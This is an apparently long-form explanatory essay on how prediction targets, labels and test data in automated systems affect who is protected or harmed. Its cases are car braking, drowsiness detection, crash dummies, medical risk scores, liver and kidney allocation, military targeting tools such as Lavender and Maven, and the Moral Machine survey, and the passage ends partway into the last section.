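Neither car slowed at all for the strips, though both could brake for the same dummy in plain black. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have seen a set of separate bright segments instead of a human shape. They do not determine whether the sensors or the algorithms caused the failure. The Forester's only collision was also with the dummy in strips, but it slowed by 82 percent. "So it can be done," Kidd told Streetsblog USA, in *Alarming Report Shows that Two Auto-Braking Systems Can't See People* (2025). Mazda said its engineers were already using the results, with special attention to pedestrians at night. Honda said it would analyse the results closely, and called the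 tests "non-standard".

Official braking tests depend on what the dummy looks like. According to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), the dummies in its standard test wear black shirts and blue trousers, and the Honda CR-V had earned an "advanced" rating at night. Kidd and Spivey warn that a uniform dummy may encourage carmakers to design narrowly for it.

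Most of the trials were in difficult conditions, so the hit rates do not predict how often these cars hit people. Real safety clothing also usually has its strips on bright fluorescent fabric, which might preserve the human outline, but no one has tested this. Road workers have reason to worry, though it has not been proven that these cars would fail to brake for them.

### Cameras that watch the driver

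Some cars point a camera at the driver's face and sound an alert if the driver seems drowsy. In November 2026, the European research project ALFIE published *Who does drowsiness detection protect?*, an audit of six detection models on about 2,000 images. On a scale of 0 to 100, each model scored 27 to 42 points lower for the ethnic group it served worst than for the one it served best. One model missed 31 percent of drowsy women and 15 percent of drowsy men. Two models looked fair only because their results were close to random guessing.

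Most of the models also did worse on people with glasses, which can cover the eyes. If the lenses hide a driver's eyelids, more pictures from the same camera will not show whether the eyes are closing. Many cars instead detect drowsiness from the driver's steering, which glasses don't affect. The ethnic gaps are harder to explain. ALFIE argues that they cannot simply be due to too few examples, because Middle Eastern drivers were among the worst served even though they were one of the largest groups in the test images. But the models may have been trained on few Middle Eastern faces. Most of the models were publicly available, so the figures may not hold for the systems that carmakers install.

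### Crash-test dummies

A crash-test dummy is a measuring instrument too. Its sensors record forces and movements, which engineers convert into a probability of injury using results from tests on donated human bodies. NHTSA's *Progress with THOR-05F, WorldSID-05F, and Female Crash Safety Research* (2026) says that early dummies represented a midsize man, and that designers scaled this body down to represent a small woman. The female dummy used in American safety tests has therefore had largely male proportions.

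In similar crashes, women in the front seats of cars from model years 1960 to 2009 were 18.3 percent more likely to die than men. For model years 2010 to 2020, the difference was 6.3 percent. Women still have higher odds of most moderate or worse injuries in frontal crashes, especially to the legs. But for many serious injuries, including those to the head and chest, NHTSA found no statistically significant difference between women and men.

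How much of this is due to the dummies is disputed. In a study of fatal crashes, age, height, seat position or use of restraints affected 32 percent of the women and 18 percent of the men. NHTSA's computer simulations also suggest that skeletal shape and seating position affect chest injuries. A better dummy cannot change a person's age or height, but it can show engineers how a seat belt loads a smaller chest. The fall from 18.3 to 6.3 percent shows that the gap is not fixed by biology. It happened as carmakers adopted better air bags and seat belts, before the new female dummy was ready, so the old dummies did not prevent progress.

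The new dummy, THOR-05F, is modeled on female bodies in both its shape and its response to a crash. *NHTSA's THOR-05F Development Update* (Hutter, Moorhouse and colleagues, 2026) scores how closely each dummy behaves like a human body, with lower scores being better. The new dummy averages 1.21 overall and scores 1.50 for the chest, compared with 2.66 and 4.25 for the old one. Making the chest lifelike had also made it fragile. An earlier version's ribs bent permanently in a rear-seat test, and the redesign that fixed this slightly worsened the chest score, from 1.4 to 1.5.

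The US Department of Transportation released the design for a female crash test dummy in November 2025. Carmakers can buy and test with it, but NBC News' *Federal government to require car companies to use female crash test dummies* reported that official new-car tests were not expected to use it until 2027 or 2028. The headline was premature, because the government must first publish a final rule, after which the dummy "will be considered" for the tests (Michigan Public, 2025). According to its 2026 report, NHTSA was still working on the criteria for converting the dummy's measurements into injury risks and was planning more crash tests in whole cars.

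The THOR-05F crash-test dummy represents a woman smaller than about 95 percent of women. NHTSA has supported a computer model of the average woman and is collecting data that could help decide whether a physical dummy is also needed.

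## How does the choice of what to predict decide who gets medical care?

A system can be trained to predict the wrong thing even when every measurement is correct. If developers use a proxy for illness, such as cost, the system may predict cost accurately but illness poorly, and testing its predictions against cost will not reveal the mistake.

Suppose a health system wants to help people with many illnesses and uses predicted cost to find them. If it spends s dollars per illness on the members of some group, a patient with H illnesses costs s × H, and gets help when that exceeds a cut-off c. In other words, the patient needs

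H > c / s.

If patients get help when their predicted cost exceeds $12,000, those in a group on which the health system spends $3,000 per illness need more than four illnesses to qualify, while those in a group on which it spends $2,400 need more than five. More records would make the cost predictions more accurate but wouldn't change either threshold.

### Cost in place of illness

Many American health systems run high-risk care management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers apply this kind of software to roughly 200 million people a year.

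Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used piece of software. They had its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, and the patients' costs, diagnoses and laboratory results. The software used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the following year. The hospital automatically put forward anyone with a score above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

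Black patients at the 97th percentile of scores had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score. Yet the software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. In the top 5 percent of scores, actual costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. A developer who checked the predictions against costs for each group would have found almost nothing wrong.

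The two results fit together because hospitals and doctors spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients' costs were $1,801 a year lower than those of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but insurance doesn't provide transport or time off work, and earlier research also found distrust among Black patients and prejudice among doctors. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

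By using this cut-off, the hospital implicitly valued a Black patient's condition at about 79 percent of a White patient's (3.8 ÷ 4.8), assuming patients benefit from the programme in proportion to their number of conditions. There is no sign that anyone intended this.

The study's best-known figure comes from a simulation that raised the Black share of patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The researchers replaced healthier White patients above this cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. But they never brought in sick White patients from below the cut-off, so ranking patients by illness would not necessarily produce the same share.

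A separate experiment gives a better idea of what a different label would do. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models the same way on the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3 percent of patients each model ranked highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
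| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The manufacturer had a reasonable argument for predicting cost, since the programmes are partly meant to save money and the industry judged such software by how well it predicted spending. But the programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies and hospital stays, which are the avoidable costs in the table. The model trained on illness captured almost as much of those costs as the model trained on total costs.

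Doctors made the final enrollment decisions but corrected little of the disparity. The patients they enrolled were 19.2 percent Black, compared with the 18.3 percent expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new label that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. As of 2019, the new label was planned for a future version and had not been added to the product hospitals were using.

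The problem extended beyond one product. Singh and Ramamurthy (2019), in *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, found that care-management models trained on a nationally representative American survey picked up the same bias. Obermeyer and colleagues later wrote a guide for developers, which is quoted in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021). They wrote that algorithms that predict the wrong thing are "far more common" than algorithms that predict the right thing but do so inaccurately for some groups, and that a model trained to predict a biased proxy will be biased whatever inputs it uses.

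The inputs also matter. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) trains simple and complex models to predict costs, using the data that Obermeyer and colleagues released. It concludes that when developers have only a proxy label, leaving out some inputs can make a model both more accurate about need and more equitable. Presumably a model with less data on past spending is less able to learn which patients tend to get little care.

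A label based on health can still reflect unequal access to care. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) gives the example of diabetes screening. Black patients see primary care doctors less often than White patients with the same health-related attributes, so more of their diabetes may go undiagnosed, and a model trained on diagnoses would then underestimate their risk. A count of chronic conditions has the same weakness, because it includes only conditions a doctor has found. The 26.7 percent in the table may therefore still be too low.

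*Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) describes another problem, which better labels cannot completely solve. Records show what happened to patients under the care they received, but doctors often need to know what would have happened under different care. In a well-known case, a model predicted that pneumonia was less dangerous for people with asthma. Those patients did have fewer complications, but only because hospitals had sent them to intensive care. A hospital that followed the model and stopped sending them there would have put them in danger.

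### Five years of life with a new liver

Deciding who should get a donated liver requires predicting how long each patient would live with it and how long without it. About 700 people in the United Kingdom are waiting for a liver at any time. Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that until 2018, livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its patients by estimated need.

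The British Liver Trust, a charity, describes three goals the National Health Service considered for a national system for allocating livers. The service could give livers to the sickest patients, which prevents deaths on the waiting list but may use livers on people who won't live long afterwards. It could give them to the patients who would live longest after surgery, but sicker patients would die waiting. Or it could rank patients by benefit, the extra life the liver would give them, which combines the other two goals. According to *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, simulations showed that ranking by benefit would reduce deaths on the waiting list and maximise years of life.

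The NHS chose benefit. Its Transplant Benefit Score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* For each available liver, a computer calculates

score = expected years alive with the liver − expected years alive without it,

and offers the liver to the patient with the highest score. But both predictions count only the next five years.

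In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain the limit's effect. About 85 percent of patients survive five years after a transplant, so the first term comes to about 4.5 years for nearly every group. Since it hardly varies, the ranking depends mostly on the second term, how long patients would live without a transplant, and so mainly measures need even though it was meant to measure benefit.

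Suppose a liver goes to the patient who would gain the most years of life from a transplant over the next five years. Without a transplant, a 30-year-old woman would live for three of those years and a 60-year-old man for two. With one, each would live for 4.5, so she would gain 1.5 years, he would gain 2.5, and he gets the liver. But if she would live 30 more years with the transplant and he would live 12, their total gains are closer to 27 years and 10.

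The developers chose five years because they had data for only that long. In 2015, before the system was in use, a patient group warned through official channels that the limit would understate how much younger patients could gain.

The limit doesn't account for the whole disadvantage, however. In the example, a rule that put the sickest first would also choose the man. The evidence on how the score treats age itself is more troubling. Attia and colleagues modelled the score's effects in 2024, and PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025) quotes them as finding that it predicts more benefit for older patients, even those not ill enough to join the waiting list, than for many younger patients with severe disease. That ranking seems hard to defend on any of the three goals.

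Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times that nobody under 45 could score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. They could still receive livers in other ways. About half of donated livers come from people whose hearts have stopped, and local centres allocate those without using the score. But younger patients waited an average of 156 days longer than patients over 60, according to the website agediscrimination.info.

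American data suggest that being young can either raise or lower the benefit of a transplant. In *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation*, patients aged 18 to 29 gained 4.93 years from a transplant, while patients aged 50 to 69 gained 6.30. One reason is that the younger patients lived longer without a transplant, 7.64 years compared with 4.81. These figures also leave out later decades, because they count survival only within a limited period.

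The health service defends the score by saying that it saves as many lives as possible. Deaths on the waiting list fell in the first two years, and survival after transplant did not get worse. Livers shifted from younger to older patients, and death rates evened out across ages. Someone who thinks that everyone on the list should face the same risk of dying could call that fair. Narayanan and colleagues accept that the scheme saves more lives than the old one, but suspect that this is because it assesses need better, or because the move from regional to national lists helped patients in places that had been short of livers.

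There are also reasons to limit how many future years a score counts. Predictions decades ahead are unreliable, and rich people tend to live longer than poor people. A score that counted every expected year and used every predictor of long life could rank a rich patient above an equally ill poor one. Developers who wanted to credit young people for the decades ahead would have to decide which reasons for expecting a long life should count.

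The score also wrongly predicted that patients with cancer would survive longer without a transplant than similar patients without cancer, so patients with cancer rarely got livers through it in its first three years. The developers built separate models for the two groups from different data, which may explain the mistake. Defenders of the score replied that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after early transplants, because the cancer returns. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, revised the estimates in October 2022 but kept the five-year limit.

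Predicting only survival also leaves out how people live while they wait. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) uses the term "omitted payoffs" for things that matter to a decision but are missing from the prediction. PSC Support, a charity for people with a chronic disease of the bile ducts, collected examples in a joint response with six other patient groups. One patient itched so severely that they could hardly sleep. Another, who was 27 at transplant, had planned suicide after two years on the list. The groups asked the NHS to take quality of life into account and to consider giving more weight to years of survival beyond the fifth.

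The NHS has since reviewed the scheme. According to PSC Support, the review recommended scoring patients by need and not using age as an unadjusted variable. Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe had co-written the 2024 study of the score's effect on younger patients. A score based on need could stop putting patients at a disadvantage for being young, but it would still not count the decades of life they stand to gain.

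### Race in a test of kidney function

Doctors judge how advanced kidney disease is by how fast the kidneys filter blood. Measuring this directly is laborious, so laboratories estimate it from the patient's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle. For about two decades, American laboratories commonly multiplied the estimate by a fixed number if the patient was Black.

The multiplier came from an equation published in 1999 by researchers on the Modification of Diet in Renal Disease study. They had measured filtration directly in 1,628 people with kidney disease, only 197 of them Black. At the same creatinine level, the Black participants' kidneys filtered faster on average, which the researchers attributed to greater muscle mass, with little evidence. A 2009 equation drew on a larger sample but still included a multiplier, of about 1.16. Researchers built race into these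 calculations, whereas pulse oximeters fail some patients because their makers took too little account of skin colour. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* notes that doctors had no standard way to decide whom to count as Black, which was a particular problem with people who identify as multiracial.

In the United States, people with advanced kidney disease can begin to build up waiting time for a transplant when their estimated kidney function falls to 20 millilitres per minute (adjusted for body size) or below, according to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*. Suppose a patient's estimate is 18 without the multiplier. If her doctor records her as Black, it becomes 18 × 1.16, or 20.9, and she cannot start building up time until her estimate without the multiplier falls to about 17.2.

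*Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* measured how long a race multiplier delayed eligibility for a kidney transplant in a group of Black patients with chronic kidney disease. The multiplier raised their estimated glomerular filtration rate, a measure of kidney function, by an average of 4.8 mL/min/1.73 m². Without it, the median time for the estimate to fall below 20, the threshold for joining the transplant waiting list, was 1.9 years shorter.

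Whether the multiplier made the estimates more accurate depends on the patients' kidney function. An earlier study of the same group found that leaving it out increased the average difference between estimated and measured filtration across the whole range of kidney function. But near the threshold for a transplant, where treatment depends on the estimate, the estimates with the multiplier were too high.

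Removing the race adjustment from estimates of kidney function also carried risks. *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* calculated that about 981,000 more Black adults would count as having chronic kidney disease, raising the share from 5.8 to 10.4 percent. Some would get treatment earlier, but doctors also use the estimate to set drug doses, and if it is too low, they may withhold a drug or give too little of it.

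In 2020, two American medical societies set up a task force on estimating kidney function. Over ten months, it compared 26 methods and heard from patients as well as doctors, then recommended an equation that does not use race. In June 2022, the national transplant network made race-neutral estimates compulsory for everyone joining the waiting list. This didn't help Black patients who had joined late and were already waiting, so the network also required transplant centres to correct their waiting times.

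The correction helped only patients whose records showed when they would have qualified. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 eligible patients at one hospital. By April 2024, 109 had been credited with extra waiting time, with a median gain of 1.7 years and a maximum of 21. Another 104 got no credit because the hospital lacked the necessary laboratory results. Of the rest, 26 already had a transplant, 26 were no longer on the list and nine had died. Patients who rarely saw a doctor before their kidneys failed are probably the least likely to have old test results, so the correction may miss the people with the worst access to care.

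### Doesn't every rule favour someone?

There are not enough livers, kidneys or nurses for everyone, so any rule will put some patients ahead of others. A defender of these systems could reply that their critics only want different patients to come first.

That reply is a weak defense of the care-management software, because the label failed to serve a goal that the manufacturer and its critics shared. Hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, and nobody argued that a Black patient should have to be sicker than a White one to qualify.

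The kidney dispute was largely about the factual question of whether the multiplier improved the estimate where decisions depended on it. It also involved a judgment about inductive risk, namely whether overestimates or underestimates would do more harm. For years doctors applied the multiplier without telling many of their patients that there was a choice.

NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* states two aims: more years of life from donated livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list. People can reasonably reject these aims. Some would favour a 30-year-old because she has not yet had the chance to live her life, even if an older patient would gain as many years. Others would give every patient on the list an equal claim. The five-year limit is harder to defend, because the NHS adopted it for lack of data and it works against the first aim.

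Narayanan and colleagues do not object to maximising benefit as such, but they think health systems should adopt the principle only through a democratic process, not because it is easy to calculate. The public did have a say in the liver scheme, and patients identified the problem with the limit three years before the scheme began, but the NHS went ahead anyway. Consultation gives a rule little authority if those in charge don't have to answer objections.

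Whoever sets the rule also has to explain it to the people it affects. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who needed a liver, learned by accident that a score would decide her place in the queue. When she asked the NHS how it worked, officials repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. She found a web calculator that the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team had built, and used it to see how the score treated younger patients. She could not appeal, and her doctors could not override the result.

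Involving the public can delay improvements. An American scheme for matching kidneys to patients drew on public participation, which uncovered flaws its developers had missed. But the process took a decade, and according to Narayanan and colleagues, a far worse system stayed in place the whole time.

Protest can be faster. On 2 December 2026, after pressure from doctors and families, NHS Blood and Transplant announced that children would get much higher priority for suitable adult hearts from the following week. Children had ranked behind adults for hearts from donors aged 16 or over and had waited five times as long, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026). The change may well be right, but parents of sick children win sympathy more easily than older people whose livers have been damaged by drinking, and a health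 service that responds only to pressure will tend to neglect patients the public finds hard to like.

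## What do military targeting data assume about who may be killed?

Some armies look for enemy fighters using risk scores like those hospitals use to rank patients for help, and a high score can get a person killed. The laws of war allow attacks on members of an armed group and on civilians who take a direct part in the fighting, and they presume that a person is a civilian. Phone records and photographs rarely show who belongs to an armed group, so these systems instead measure how closely someone's recorded behaviour resembles that of known fighters.

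### Learning from a list of fighters

Developers start with a list of people they believe to be fighters and with surveillance records on a whole population. A model learns which features are more common among the people on the list, then scores everyone else by how closely they resemble those people. This is called positive-unlabelled learning, because the only labelled examples are of fighters. Nobody is labelled a civilian, so the unlabelled group contains both civilians and undiscovered fighters.

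From such data a model can learn only how likely a person with certain features is to be on the list. Turning that into the probability that the person is a fighter takes an assumption about how many fighters the list has missed. If c is the share of all fighters who are on the list, and they are a random sample of fighters, then

P(fighter) = P(on the list) / c.

Suppose the list has 5,000 names, and people with a certain pattern of phone calls have a 10 percent chance of being on it. If the army believes there are 30,000 fighters, then c, the share of fighters on the list, is 1/6, and the estimated probability that someone with that pattern is a fighter is 60 percent. If it believes there are 15,000, c is 1/3 and the probability is 30 percent. The higher estimate of the number of fighters doubles the suspicion against a person whose behaviour is the same in both cases. The list is also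 unlikely to be a random sample of fighters, since it names people an intelligence service was already watching.

### What is known about Lavender

The best-known case is Lavender, which the Israeli military has used in Gaza. In February 2023, the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gave a lecture about a tool "for finding new terrorists" and said that people set the threshold and make the decisions. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that the tool uses positive-unlabelled learning, and believes it is either Lavender or a tool that shares its technology.

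Most of the rest comes from *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war described the system anonymously. The Israeli military (IDF, 2024) rejects such claims in an online description of its tools, last updated in October 2026.

| Question | Anonymous officers | Israeli military |
|---|---|---|
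| What is Lavender? | A system that rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they are to be a militant | A database that cross-references existing intelligence |
| What happened after it marked someone? | Early in the war, officers often checked only that the person was male, which took about 20 seconds | An analyst must examine each case independently, and an authorised officer must approve it |
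| How many bystander deaths were allowed? | Up to 15 or 20 for a junior militant, and more than 100 for some commanders | No general allowance, because commanders assess each strike individually |

The military mostly describes its rules, while the officers describe what they say happened in practice, so their accounts conflict less than they seem to. But in an April 2024 statement, published in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database*, the military also said it does not use an AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist", which is hard to reconcile with the lecture. The claims about practice remain unconfirmed. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the military used its tools, and *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, notes that nobody can fully check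 the reports without access to the systems.

### Who counted as a fighter?

One of the officers had worked with the team that trained Lavender. He told +972 Magazine that the team used "Hamas operative" loosely, and that the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. If so, the labels were broader than the military's definition of a lawful target, which covers members of an armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, and people who directly take part in hostilities.

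A loosely applied label also endangers people who were never labelled. A civil defence worker may call hospitals, drivers and dozens of families in a week. If enough such workers are on the list, the model will associate that calling pattern with militancy and give higher scores to other civilians who share it. The officer made the same argument and added that it holds even if one thinks the ministry's employees deserve to be killed.

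Human Rights Watch is concerned that a model trained on the Israeli military's broad definitions of terrorism would flag many civilians. In the West Bank, the military has banned Palestinian human rights organisations as terrorist groups. Human Rights Watch does not claim to know whether Lavender's developers used such definitions. It also points to a book by Unit 8200's commander, which suggests that repeatedly changing phones or addresses could raise a person's score, although civilians do both in a war that has driven most people from their homes.

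The officers also say the threshold changed. On days when the system produced too few targets, one said, "we attacked at a lower threshold". Rudner's argument does not support this, since a mistake was no less bad on a day with few targets.

The reported check on each target's sex could not catch men who were marked by mistake. Officers assumed that any marked woman was an error, since the armed groups' military wings have no women. But if the system marked civilian women because of whom they called, it presumably marked civilian men for the same reason, and those men passed the check. The number of women marked would have helped officers estimate how many civilian men were marked this way.

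### What a 10 percent error means

"90 percent accurate" can describe very different systems. Suppose that 30,000 of Gaza's 2.3 million residents were fighters, a number chosen only for illustration, and that a rule classified 90 percent of fighters and 90 percent of civilians correctly. It would mark 27,000 fighters and

0.10 × 2,270,000 = 227,000 civilians.

Almost nine in ten of the people it marked would be civilians, because there are so many more civilians to be wrong about.

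According to +972 Magazine, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved sweeping use of the system's results, about two weeks into the war. Officers said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak, though the military denies that such a kill list existed. If the 90 percent figure held for all of them, about 3,700 had no affiliation with Hamas. According to an analysis from the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the US military academy at West Point, the system may have misidentified thousands of civilians. Nobody has published how many of the people it marked were then attacked.

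The number of mistakes could have been higher, because the error rate came from a sample taken at only one threshold. People just below a cut-off resemble known fighters less, so a larger share of them will be civilians. If 27,000 people cleared the original threshold with an error rate of 10 percent, and lowering it added 10,000 people with an error rate of 40 percent, the system would have wrongly marked 6,700 people (2,700 + 4,000), or 18 percent of the total.

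It is also unclear what the staff counted as correct. Hamas governed Gaza and employed civilians as well as fighters. A checker who asked only whether someone was affiliated with Hamas would have counted the marking of a police clerk as correct. Elsewhere +972 Magazine describes the 10 percent as people outside Hamas's military wing, which implies a stricter test. If the staff used the looser test, their check would have repeated the error in the training labels and so failed to detect it.

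### A limit that no model learned

A score like Lavender's estimates whether someone is a fighter. Commanders decide separately how many other people the army may kill to reach that person, so two armies could use the same model and permit very different numbers of deaths. One officer told +972 Magazine that the limit for junior militants was 15 in the first week, then fell to five and later rose again. Peter Gersten, an American general who helped command the campaign against Islamic State, said in 2021 that the limit for a low-level commander in that campaign was typically zero, and that he needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians.

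If the reports are right, the limit on bystander deaths per strike mattered far more than the model's error rate. With an error rate of 10 percent and a limit of 15, one in ten strikes would target a wrongly marked person on average, and the ten together could kill up to 150 bystanders. A perfect model would prevent the mistaken strike, sparing that person and up to 15 bystanders, but the other nine strikes could still kill up to 135. Lowering the limit to five would reduce the maximum from 150 to 50 without improving the model. Actual deaths would often be below these maximums.

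The law sets no fixed limit on civilian deaths but forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage, which is why the military's insistence on individual assessment matters. A standing allowance would skip that comparison and treat the death of any junior militant as worth up to 15 other lives. Somebody would have chosen that number, whereas the valuation was implicit in most of the driving and medical cases.

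The limit's effect still depends on data, because commanders have to estimate how many people are in a building. In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found data in the source code of an Israeli evacuation website that appeared to come from systems for monitoring the population and projecting civilian harm. The population figures matched a ten-year-old census, though the organisation could not confirm where the data came from or how the military used them. The military also tracked about a million mobile phones, but the territory had more than twice as many people and hardly any electricity, so a house could appear empty when the family inside had no working phones. If commanders estimate that three people are in a building that holds twelve, a limit of five would allow a strike that could kill all twelve.

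### A label that was once true

A label can also become false over time. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, American missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that military investigators had provisionally found the United States responsible and that the strike had relied on outdated data. The site had once been part of a neighbouring naval base. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed, according to KEYT, while American reports put the number of children killed at about 120.

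The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises Los Angeles Times reporting that an analyst noticed a change at the site in 2019 and recorded it in a software tool that had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database, which still listed it as a naval facility.

Sources disagree about how much AI contributed to the strike on an Iranian school. The military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which included Anthropic's Claude model and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people and old data. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) recounts that officials who spoke to Bloomberg about an unreleased Pentagon review listed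 overreliance on AI among the causes, along with outdated imagery and staffing cuts. Both accounts could be right, since software that draws on a database inherits its labels, and a longer list of targets leaves less time to check each one.

Keeping a military label in a database until someone removes it means assuming that whatever was once a target still is. The Pentagon could make such labels expire unless an analyst renewed them. Neglect would then cause the military to miss some valid targets rather than kill civilians.

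### Would people do worse without the software?

Defenders of these tools contrast them with exhausted and angry people. One officer who used Lavender trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". The Israeli military says its tools keep analysts better informed and reduce errors. An automatic comparison with public maps might also have prevented the Minab strike by flagging the school for human review. RUSI agrees that AI could improve targeting, but judges that Israel has used it more for speed than accuracy.

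The published evidence gives the defence little support so far. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Newer models may do much better, and the figures do not show how well analysts do with Maven's help. Correctly detecting a vehicle also provides no evidence about whether the people inside may be attacked. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 raid in Syria during which Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and a commander called in a strike on it. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. He says they were farm labourers on their way home, which the US military does not accept.

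Maven reached Somalia in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) cites counts from Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm. Airwars recorded 64 alleged American strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven arrived, and 153 alleged strikes and at least 79 civilian deaths in the two years after. The minimum number of civilian deaths per strike rose from 0.39 to 0.52. These counts do not show that Maven caused the rise, because the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes shortly before, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

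Developers first trained Maven's models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. An official who worked on the project called the country "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars, and the journalist Katrina Manson writes that "the operational risks of messing up weren't as high" there. Somalis are unlikely to have agreed that a mistake mattered less. An army decides who bears the risk of an unreliable system's errors when it chooses where to try the system out.

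A fair test of the defence would give analysts the same past cases with and without the software, and compare their answers with evidence that investigators gathered later. It would count both the civilians they marked as fighters and the fighters they missed. A field test would have to keep the rules on thresholds and bystanders the same, because changing them could hide the software's effect.

A lower error rate does not necessarily mean fewer deaths. If analysts working alone mark 100 people with a 15 percent error rate, they wrongly mark 15. If software lets them mark 3,000 people with a 10 percent error rate, they wrongly mark 300. A defender of the software could answer that the army would have shelled whole districts without it, in which case the software might still have saved lives. Testing that claim requires evidence of what the army would otherwise have done, such as its earlier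 plans or its conduct in similar battles.

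## What happens when people's judgments about whose life to save become data?

Commanders in Gaza reportedly decided themselves how many bystander deaths were acceptable for a given target. Some researchers have instead asked the public whose lives a machine should put first, and converted the answers into numbers that software can use. These data explicitly record moral judgments, but the people who collect them still decide whom to ask, what to ask, and which answers to allow.

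### The Moral Machine

In June 2016, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched a website called the Moral Machine. It showed visitors cartoons of an automated car whose brakes had failed. The car could stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. In one scenario, three elderly people are crossing on a red signal, and the car can spare them only by hitting a barrier, killing the man, woman and boy inside the car. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed the 39.61 million decisions that some 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories had made by December 2017.

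The website drew each group of one to five from 20 characters. A session had 13 scenarios, two for each of six attributes (species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status) and one generated at random. The website also randomly varied three other attributes: which group would die if the car did nothing, whether a group was in the car or on the road, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

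For each attribute, the researchers compared how often visitors spared the two kinds of group. For age, the effect is

P(visitors spare the younger group) − P(visitors spare the older group).

The other attributes varied at random, so they largely cancel out. The effect for age was 0.49. Visitors had to spare one group or the other, so the two probabilities add up to 1. They therefore spared the younger group about 74.5 percent of the time and the older group about 25.5 percent. The weakest effect, 0.06 in favour of staying on course, corresponds to a split of 53 to 47.

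The three strongest preferences were for sparing people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. There were weaker preferences for sparing people crossing legally, people of higher status, fitter people, women, and pedestrians over passengers, and for staying on course.

Awad and colleagues then grouped 130 countries into three clusters by the strength of these preferences. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one consists of Latin America, France and some countries with French influence. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also had a stronger preference for women and fit people, and a weaker preference for people over pets.

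### Who answered, and what they could choose

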